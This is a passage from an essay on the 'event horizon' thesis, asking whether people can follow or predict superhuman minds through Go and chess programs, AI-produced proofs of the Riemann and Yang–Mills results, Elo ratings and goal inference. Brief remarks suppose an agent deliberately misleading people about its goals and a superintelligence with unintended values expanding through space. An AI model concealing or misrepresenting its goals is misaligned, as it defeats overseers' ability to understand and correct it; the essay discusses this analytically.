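If there are things that no amount of time would let us work out, then minds better than ours should eventually produce results that we can't follow. The dog comparison implies this but doesn't show how much better those minds have to be. Machines already exceed people at several board games and, since 2026, at proving some kinds of theorem, so there is a short record to examine. A dog can't check, follow, discover or anticipate anything in relativity, but people have usually been able to do at least one of these with a superhuman result.

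### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players seldom made this move so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Commentators suspected a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied, and he lost the game.

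AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, put the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000, so hardly anyone would have discovered or anticipated it. Following it was much easier. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said it was "not a human move", but he also called it beautiful once he saw how the stone worked with the others on the board. The usual explanation is that AlphaGo gave up territory at the side in return for influence over the centre. Go players have weighed territory against influence for centuries, so they already had the concepts they needed to understand the move. They had misjudged how much territory that influence was worth, and professionals now play such moves themselves.

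The explanation gives a reason for the move but doesn't prove that it was the best one. A player who wants to know whether the same idea works in a different position will often have to check with a program.

People have also won with play that Go programs handled badly. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as its own move 37, and AlphaGo answered badly and lost. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a later program that normally beats any professional. He slowly surrounded one of its large groups of stones, a danger it failed to detect. Another program had found this weakness by playing KataGo repeatedly. Pelrine learned the method from that program's games and used it without a computer's help.

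### What players learned from the programs

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, rather than one clever move that might have been unusually easy to explain. It compares each move with what a superhuman program would have done, using 58 billion simulated positions. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

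The improvement doesn't show how much the players understood. A player can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing the reasons for them, and a memorised move counts as new if no professional has played it before. No group of professionals went without the programs, so other changes in training may also have contributed. Shin and colleagues concluded only that AI may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new moves.

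Chess provides a more direct test of understanding. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself, so it can't have taken its ideas from people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, meaning patterns of internal activity that go with choosing one plan over another. They discarded concepts that human games already contained and any that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they found positions that illustrated it well.

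Four top grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have made and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that goes beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp".

The grandmasters did more than follow an explanation, because they had to find good moves in positions they hadn't seen. But four players is a very small sample, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice. More importantly for the event horizon thesis, the researchers discarded whatever a weaker network couldn't learn, which removed the concepts people were most likely to be unable to learn. So some of AlphaZero's new ideas can be taught, but the experiment doesn't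 show what share.

### Checking a proof without following it

In games, a player can test an idea by seeing who wins, but anyone who wanted to check a mathematical proof used to have to follow it. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets people check a proof without knowing why the argument takes the route it does. It breaks the argument into steps so small that a short program can confirm each one. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of this checking program in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

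The mildest case of machine checking concerns a theorem that people had already proved. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof of the odd order theorem, an important result about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked version using Coq, an older program of the same kind as Lean. The computer confirmed the theorem, but it only gave people a more reliable check of a result they had discovered and followed themselves.

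A checked proof can also mislead people trying to learn from it. On September 8, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a written paper and a computer-checked version in Lean. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two didn't match. Mathematicians had spent weeks trying to follow the paper's argument, which the computer hadn't checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs.

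### Yang–Mills and the committee

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, among other things. They trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that the full theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An OpenAI model proved this for the pure theory, which covers the carriers of the force and leaves out matter. According to OpenAI's dates, quoted by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model had a proof in ordinary language by September 9, and the Lean version was complete on October 16.

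On November 10, a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code runs to about a million lines and the written proof to 1,147 pages, which the members said they "do not claim to fully understand". The committee's paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced. No computer could answer that for the committee. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

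So the physicists understood the theorem's statement well enough to notice a gap in its wording, even though they couldn't follow all of the argument. They also recognised enough of the argument to complain that the earlier work it rests on wasn't properly credited.

Tadeusz Balaban did much of that work, developing the main techniques in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he's right, people could have discovered this proof, and the model supplied a lot more of an ability that at least one person already had. Witten called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Woit was much less impressed, and wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw "little in the way of the new ideas" that the subject needs.

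The committee may soon understand more of the proof. Woit noted in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable accounts of the proof.

### The quasi-Riemann and Riemann hypotheses

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

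Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied where it equals zero. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from some zeros that are easy to find, all of them have a real part of exactly ½. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate, so the hypothesis means that the primes are about as evenly spread as they could be.

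Mathematicians had known since the 1890s that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part below 1, but they couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts all stay at least some fixed distance below 1. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved it. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford never thought he would see the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. Yet he told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things people "had toyed with", and that they perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.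 Like move 37, the proof combines familiar ideas in a way that nobody had found.

The full hypothesis is a harder case. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had compared the statement Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people had written and vetted beforehand, and run the proof through several independent checkers.

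Checking took about a day. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half just to see all the code.

Even Alpöge follows only part of the argument. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied several key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". Other mathematicians could follow even less. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment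 for mathematics*.

People had anticipated the result, since most mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades and computers had found trillions of zeros, all where it predicts. They hadn't anticipated when it would be proved, and they don't yet know whether they were right about what a proof would look like. In March, Tao said that a proof would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Keating's first impression was that the proof's ideas are completely different from those in the quasi-Riemann proof.

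However, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's note, which traces the central idea to an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov proved an analogue of the hypothesis for certain equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them, with each zero counting m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted this way, so the equation has at most d/m solutions. The difficulty is to make m large while keeping d small. A student can easily follow that outline, but it is still far from the zeta function, and mathematicians now want to learn the steps in between.

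### Why the length is a poor guide

Some reports treated the size of the Riemann proof as a sign that it is beyond people. Other proofs suggest that size means little.

| Theorem | Lean code | Written proof | Do people follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory | about 1 million lines | 1,147 pages | In part |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 13 million lines | about 130 pages, published in 1995 | Yes |
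| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million lines | about 60,000 pages, unreleased | Very little so far |

Anthropic used Claude to produce the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the summer of 2026. It is nearly as long as the Riemann proof, though specialists have understood its argument for thirty years. It is that long because a Lean proof has to include every detail an expert would skip, including the background a published paper takes for granted.

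Alpöge also made no effort to be brief. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of the written version as 60,000 pages and quotes him as betting that most of it "is unnecessary in the end". First proofs are often clumsy. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly correct 500-page proof that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

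Two weeks is also very little time. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and although he was a human writing for other humans, experts didn't finish writing full accounts of it until 2006. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft explaining the methods of the Riemann proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage looks forward to learning more "as we collectively come to understand it".

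He may be too hopeful, since a short, readable proof might not exist. If the argument depends on thousands of cases that have nothing in common, no notation will turn them into one idea. But nobody has yet given a reason to think the proof is like that.

### What a verdict is worth

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. The Riemann hypothesis still has no proof by that standard. They have a point about what mathematicians want, but the event horizon thesis depends less on whether the result counts as a proof than on what people can do with it. People can already do a good deal with it.

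In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its correctness depended on a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. A later version needs only the part of that hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude have now proved. To test a number n, a computer makes one quick calculation with each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. Anyone who runs the test can now be sure that it never gives a wrong answer, even if they have no idea why the hypothesis is true.

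Nobody can give a dog a theorem that it can apply without understanding. People can use a verdict because they understand the question, and they have kept that ability in all of these cases.

However, people who receive only a verdict still depend on the machine for the next result. Someone who learns an idea can apply it to problems its discoverer never considered, as Alpöge did with Stepanov's, but knowing only that a theorem is true lets them derive only its consequences. Tao has argued that mathematicians should therefore place more value on digesting proofs and less on producing them, and that the most valuable stage comes when a theorem receives "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett).

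AI has solved hundreds of long-standing math problems since September, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Tao's warning that results may arrive faster than people can review them. As with Hutter's backlog of recordings, people lack the time, not the ability.

### How near a wall could be

For years, machines have been far better than any person at Go and chess, and players have learned from them. This is evidence that human understanding doesn't stop just above the level of the best human minds. If it did, machines even slightly better than those minds should have begun to produce ideas that nobody could learn. Experts also worked through the quasi-Riemann proof in less than two weeks, which is further evidence against a limit that close.

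An obvious objection is that people can follow some of these results because language models learned mathematics from human books and papers, write in human notation, and build on the work of Balaban and Stepanov. A machine that had developed its mathematics from nothing might be much harder to follow.

AlphaZero is the best example of people following superhuman results, because it started with only the rules of chess and grandmasters still learned some of its concepts. But chess has simple rules that people invented, and every idea about it involves only 64 squares and at most 32 pieces. Ideas about economies or living cells could have far more parts.

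Another reason for caution is that people chose all the questions. Riemann asked his in 1859, and OpenAI's models worked on problems that mathematicians and physicists had already stated. Every result therefore answered a question that people understood, and such results would never reveal a gap like the one that keeps Dennett's monkeys from understanding electrons. A better test would be for an AI to choose its own questions and try to explain to us why they mattered.

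Until then, the delay between checking a result and following it may be the most useful thing to watch. It was under two weeks for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. For the Riemann hypothesis, it has reached two weeks and hasn't ended. If the delay keeps growing with each generation of models, even when experts have AI systems to teach them, then the time we need to keep up with each gain in the machines' ability is rising steeply. If better models are also better at explaining, the delay could shrink while the results get deeper.

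## From not understanding a mind to not predicting the future

Even if we could never understand some of a superhuman mind's plans, however long we studied them, the event horizon thesis wouldn't follow. The thesis is about what people can foresee, and people foresee many things they don't understand. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Isaac Newton explained the tides. The thesis needs a further premise, that we can't predict what we can't understand.

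Vinge encountered a version of this premise as a young writer. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and he later tried to write a similar story about a human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, quotes his account of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author seems to need to think of a brilliant plan before giving it to a character.

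In practice, authors can work around the problem. They can make up for a gap in speed by spending a week on a remark that the character makes in a second. They can also write that the character's plan worked without explaining how, which only requires knowing what she wanted and that she was clever enough to get it.

### What the Deep Blue argument proves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, according to *Chess and Informatics*. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move without a machine's help, you could play those moves against Kasparov yourself and do as well as it did. Since you can't play that well, you can't always predict what Deep Blue will do.

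Yudkowsky used this argument to explain the strong claim of the Event Horizon school. steven0461 gives a more general version, which argues by reductio ad absurdum. If we could always predict what a superintelligence would do, we would be superintelligences ourselves. We aren't, so we can't.

The reductio is valid, but it shows only that we can't predict every action. If an opponent captures Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can recapture, a beginner will usually guess that it will. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superhuman mind couldn't surprise us with better moves.

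A reader of that entry objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute a person would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its thinking. The objection shows that the argument applies to a gap in speed as much as to a gap in intelligence. We can't predict the moves because we lack time, so the argument can't show that anything is permanently unknowable.

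It is also possible to understand how a system makes decisions without being able to predict them. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves because they had written the rules, but they couldn't predict which move it would choose.

Unpredictable actions don't require a superior mind either. Two grandmasters of equal strength often surprise each other, and nobody can foresee all of a beginner's blunders. We don't think an event horizon separates us from our neighbours, even though we can't predict exactly what they will say at breakfast.

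### Moves and results

Chess ratings show how much people can predict without knowing the moves. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number based on past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

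| Rating lead, d | Stronger player's expected score, E | Weaker player's expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

As the stronger player improves, a spectator who barely knows the rules gets worse at guessing that player's moves, because more of them depend on things she can't see. But her forecast of the result goes from even odds to near certainty. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, and presents it as a reason to reject the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

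In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what a weak chess player can mean by saying that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster. In any position, the weak player would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. His belief changes only his prediction of the final position, which he expects to be one of the many that count as wins for Kasparov.

Arbital illustrates this extra knowledge with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the spectator assigns a probability to each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Her forecasts of the next move are the same for both players. If she always gives a total of 10% to moves that look like blunders, she expects to see about four such moves from either player in a 40-move game. But RandomBlue's will mostly be real blunders, and it will probably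 lose. When Deep Blue makes a move that looks like a blunder, she should suspect that the move is good for a reason she missed. The commentators who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake were, in effect, judging it as if RandomBlue had played it.

Forecasts based on strength can still fail. A rating summarises games already played, and anyone who bet on KataGo against Pelrine because of its rating would have lost money. We have no record of contests between people and a superintelligence over the future of the world, so any estimate of the superintelligence's lead would be a guess.

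Whether people can predict the outcome also depends on the superhuman mind's opponent. The result is easy to predict when one side is far more capable, but if two superhuman minds of about equal ability wanted different things, people could predict neither their moves nor the winner. A world with several such minds might therefore be harder to predict than a world with one.

### Knowing what a mind wants

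A spectator at a chess game knows what both players want. *Belief in Intelligence* shows how much one can predict from such knowledge outside chess, using the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives him to the airport. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will end up at the airport. With three choices at each of ten junctions, there are 59,049 possible sequences of turns, and he doesn't need to know which one his friend will take, or even where in the city they started.

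He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. From this he can predict where the journey will end without predicting any step on the way. Forecasters usually work forward through the steps instead. An astronomer, for example, starts from the planets' present positions and calculates where they will be at each later moment.

One reader found this unremarkable. He wrote that if you set a thermostat to 20 °C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, although you can't predict when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The prediction works because the thermostat adjusts the heating to keep the room at the set temperature. This strengthens the case against the strong horizon claim, since it means people have long relied on such predictions and can make them without understanding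 the system.

The thermostat also shows the limits of this method. Someone who knows its setting can predict the temperature but not the humidity or the gas bill. Similarly, "Kasparov wins" is true of a vast number of final positions, so someone who predicts his win still can't tell which pieces will survive. Knowing a mind's goal lets us predict only what the goal specifies, and the mind may do anything with the rest that helps or doesn't get in the way. For people living in a world that a superhuman mind was changing, the rest could matter most. A dog may correctly expect its owner to keep leaving for work each morning and have no idea that the owner's next job is in a city where the flats don't allow pets.

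### When nobody knows the goal

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom argued that people might even know a superintelligence's goals in advance. He reasoned that superintelligences will have the values their creators give them and the technology to make the world conform to those values. To predict what comes after the singularity, we would then need to work out what the creators will want. This led him to what he called the track hypothesis, that there are a fairly small number of plausible values, each with an end state that satisfies it as fully as possible, and that once events are on the track towards one of these states, they will continue until they reach it.

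Bostrom thought the future would still be hard to picture. Someone might know that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible and still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce it, or to imagine what such pleasure would feel like. He allowed that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he held that people could still predict many aspects of their behaviour.

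The weak point is the assumption that the creators succeed in giving the superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that it could end up with other values, but said that this would take a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but found it hard to see why anybody would build one. A team could build one by accident, however, if it specified its real goal badly, and the creators' values would then no longer help predict what the superintelligence would do.

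The best objection to predicting from goals is that knowing the goal is the hard part. steven0461 answers the reductio by pointing out that a superintelligence will probably get what it wants, so we can predict roughly how things will end if we know its goals. The rules of chess specify the goal, but for other cases Arbital suggests looking for a compact description of what an agent's past actions have brought about, and guessing that this is what it wants.

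Guessing goals from past behaviour works well for friends and thermostats, but the same behaviour can fit several goals. An employee who stays late every night for a year may want a promotion or a chance to rob the safe. Both goals explain her behaviour so far, but they could lead her to act very differently later. An agent that knows people are inferring its goals can also act to mislead them, and a more intelligent agent would presumably be better at this.

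An intelligence gap could also prevent people from understanding what a superhuman mind wants. A dog can see that its owner wants to sit at a desk all evening, but it has no concept of the tax return the owner wants to finish. If no human concept fit a superhuman mind's goal, people couldn't use that goal to make predictions, even if the mind answered every question honestly.

People might still predict the means such a mind would use to reach its goals, even if they were less sure of the goals themselves. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to want many of the same means. Arbital gives the example of an engineer who finds metal pipes and superconducting cables inside an abandoned alien machine. The engineer could infer that the machine moved something through the pipes and carried energy through the cables, without knowing what the energy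 was for.

Bostrom's most definite prediction fits this pattern, although he didn't derive it that way. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Matter and energy are useful for almost any large project, so the prediction depends little on what the project is, as long as it is large. A mind that wanted only to settle one mathematical question and then switch itself off would have no use for other galaxies. Even if the sphere is certain, people can't tell from it what will be inside.

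In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on an email list for two weeks. Hal Finney, a programmer, discussed the comparison of humans with insects. He wrote that insects probably don't understand anything, so it's unfair to ask whether they understand us. He thought it fairer to ask whether their simple model of the world works as well on people as on everything else, and he believed it does. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. People might likewise predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour that they can think about at all.

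Finney was right that useful prediction doesn't require much understanding. But natural selection shaped insects' responses to large animals over millions of years, and they fail when people do something that no large animal had done before. Avoiding anything big that moves doesn't help a butterfly when a farmer sprays the field. We would have no such history with superhuman minds, and they would do new things much more often than farmers do.

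### Limits that bind every mind

Some predictions don't depend on what a mind wants, because no mind could do otherwise. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, made this case in 1998. He took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that a prediction needn't be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. We can make a useful prediction about the world after the singularity if we can say that some futures are less likely than others.

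Physics rules out some outcomes. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, and there is no evidence that either is possible. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so we can predict that no superintelligence on Earth will send a question there and get an answer in less than eight years.

People also keep finding new limits in old theories. In 1982 two groups of physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that even people who had the final laws of physics would still have plenty to learn about what those laws forbid.

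His example from computer science is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. An electronic circuit combines 1s and 0s in simple components called gates, and anyone can find its output by working through the gates in order. In the succinct version, the solver gets only a short description of a circuit that may have more gates than the universe has atoms. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary program can solve this problem efficiently in every case. A superintelligence could in principle solve it by computing for long enough, but some quite short descriptions would take more time or memory than it had.

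In his reply, Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure might be attainable. He granted that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that aren't attainable. He told another commentator that escaping the universe's apparent boundaries was in a different category from the progress he was writing about, but added that such things "no longer seem starkly impossible to me".

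A superhuman mind might discover that our physics is wrong, but new theories have so far kept nearly all the successful predictions of the old ones. Engineers still build bridges using Newton's laws, long after Einstein replaced them.

Limits like the speed of light don't settle most of what people want to know, such as who will own houses. Nielsen himself said that these limits were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions.

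There are also limits on how well any mind can predict. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty grows exponentially. This is why weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. If forecast errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, and measurements a million times more precise by only twenty. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, so beyond some point no intelligence would help. The statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable, as climate does when weather doesn't, but in some systems even the statistics change chaotically.

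Chaos weakens the contrast the event horizon thesis relies on. Where chaos severely limits how far ahead anyone can predict, a superhuman mind can't see much further than we can, so our ignorance doesn't come from a gap in intelligence. Chaos could also make a superhuman mind's success less certain. But a mind that can't predict a system may still be able to control it or protect itself from it, just as people who can't forecast next month's rain can mend the roof.

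Nobody knows how much of human affairs is like the weather in this respect. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, Scott Alexander describes a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box office takings. Reeves thinks the best human forecasters may be near the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander replies that sport is a bad test because leagues match equal teams to keep the results uncertain. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans.

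Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. If these systems keep improving, they will foresee some things that people can't, and people could learn about those things by asking. People would then be in much the same position as mathematicians with a verdict from Lean on a proof, except that nobody has a quick way to check a forecast. A forecaster can build up a record on questions that resolve within weeks, but nobody can score a fifty-year forecast until the fifty years have passed.

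In 1998 Michael Lorrey had already suggested that the horizon would move. He expected people to become more intelligent as the singularity approached and able to imagine more of what lay beyond it, so nobody would ever reach it. That may be true for those who become more intelligent, but people who only consult a better forecaster will know more about what is coming without necessarily understanding it.

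### A wall or a fog

Someone who believed the strong horizon claim, and so thought she could foresee nothing about the later world, would have no reason to prefer one way of getting there to another. She might still want to postpone it, as a patient may refuse an untested drug, so Bostrom wasn't quite right to complain that she would have no reason to steer. To choose between ways of getting there, she would need conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what is likely to happen *if* people take a certain step. Alexander lists whether AI forecasters can make these well among the questions that are still open.

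The complaint doesn't show that the strong claim is false, since the future could be both important and impossible to foresee. But it is a good test of whether anybody believes the claim, and Vinge didn't act as if he did. He told the other commentators that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer", which is a prediction about the outcome. He also wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death.

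Hanson had objected that Vinge enjoyed thinking about the world after the singularity, so he evidently didn't believe that it was unknowable. Because of the word, many intelligent people had stopped thinking past a certain point, and some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried to. Hanson asked Vinge to scold those admirers in return. Hanson himself saw no sharp horizon. He thought that our view of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, and that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog somewhat.

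In a fog, forecasting skill declines gradually the further ahead forecasters look. If they lose a tenth of their remaining skill with each further year, they have about a third of it left at ten years and an eighth at twenty, and there is no date at which it runs out. With a wall, they would lose all their remaining skill in the year the first superhuman mind arrived. An intermediate possibility is that their skill would drop sharply that year, but not to zero. Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", is closest to this.

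In an email to the list, Hanson wrote that Vinge evidently didn't mean "unknowable" literally, and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. Most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survive for another billion years, their world may be very difficult for us to picture. Vinge's view was radical because he expected the same degree of change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, so his remaining disagreement with Hanson was mostly about timing.

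Vinge answered that his point came down to the two claims he had already made, and that it left open what the later world would be like. He added that he liked to speculate about that world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That was a little unfair, because Vinge had said what sort of change he meant. But Vinge had retreated to a milder claim. It is much easier to defend than the strong one, but it isn't clear how anyone would find out that it was false.

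Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that general minds can understand higher ones in outline. His contrary intuition came largely from analogies with distributed systems, in which many separate parts work together. In his 1993 essay, he had asked what would become of the self when it could grow or shrink and minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves. In his 1998 replies, he compared superhuman minds with corporations and with bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another.

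These analogies cast more doubt on prediction than the Deep Blue argument does. Anyone who predicts from a goal assumes that some agent will keep that goal until it succeeds, as Kasparov wants to win throughout a game. If a mind merges with three others before its plan is half finished, there may be no lasting goal to reason from.

But corporations are also evidence on the other side. Although they merge, break up and replace their staff, economists can still predict that most will raise prices when their costs go up. Sullivan made a similar point on the email list. He wrote that companies already design things no single person fully understands, and that minds with direct links between them would be organised in much the same way, only more efficiently. He thought the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments were concerned.

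Vinge had moved some way towards this view. He had come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what goes on in our own minds is unconscious, and a superhuman could be rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, produced by unconsciously sorting through vast amounts of information. People might never understand how it reached its hunches. But if the part that made the decisions was roughly human, its goals might be familiar, and goals are what the visitor on the way to the airport needed to know.

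### Whether the horizon is new

The weak horizon claim also requires the difficulty to be new, but philosophers had found a very similar one before anyone worried about superintelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper attacked the belief, held by Marx's followers, that history develops by necessary laws towards a fixed end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper traced this belief to an old dream of prophecy, which astronomers encouraged when they learned to predict eclipses. Popper thought that nobody could make such unconditional predictions about societies.

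Popper's main argument, as set out in Mises Wire, is that the growth of human knowledge influences the course of history, that nobody can predict this growth by rational methods, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The second step is the important one. Popper thought that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow, because anyone who predicted next year's discovery in full detail would have made the discovery this year.

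This is the Deep Blue reductio with later generations in place of the computer. If I could always predict what future scientists will find out, I would already know it, and I don't. The argument works even if the scientists are no more intelligent than I am, as long as they come later.

Popper's argument has the same limits. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 reply, Herbert Marcuse called it premature for Popper to conclude that historicism collapses. One gap in the argument is that an outcome can be predictable even when it depends on events that aren't. Insurers don't know which of their customers will die next year, but they know roughly how many will. Chip makers planned for decades around Moore's Law without knowing which inventions would keep it going.

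The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected more bluntly in a blog post about the singularity. If it is a point past which we can't predict, he wrote, then the stock market is already a rolling singularity, and so is much of the weather. He added that futurists are bad at their job, and asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

Traders make market prices unpredictable by trying to predict them. If enough of them expect a share to go up tomorrow, they buy it today, and the price rises until they no longer expect it to go up. This only requires a large number of traders who are about equally clever, and none of them has to be superhuman. Similarly, in the top row of the Elo table, the result is a toss-up because the players are equal.

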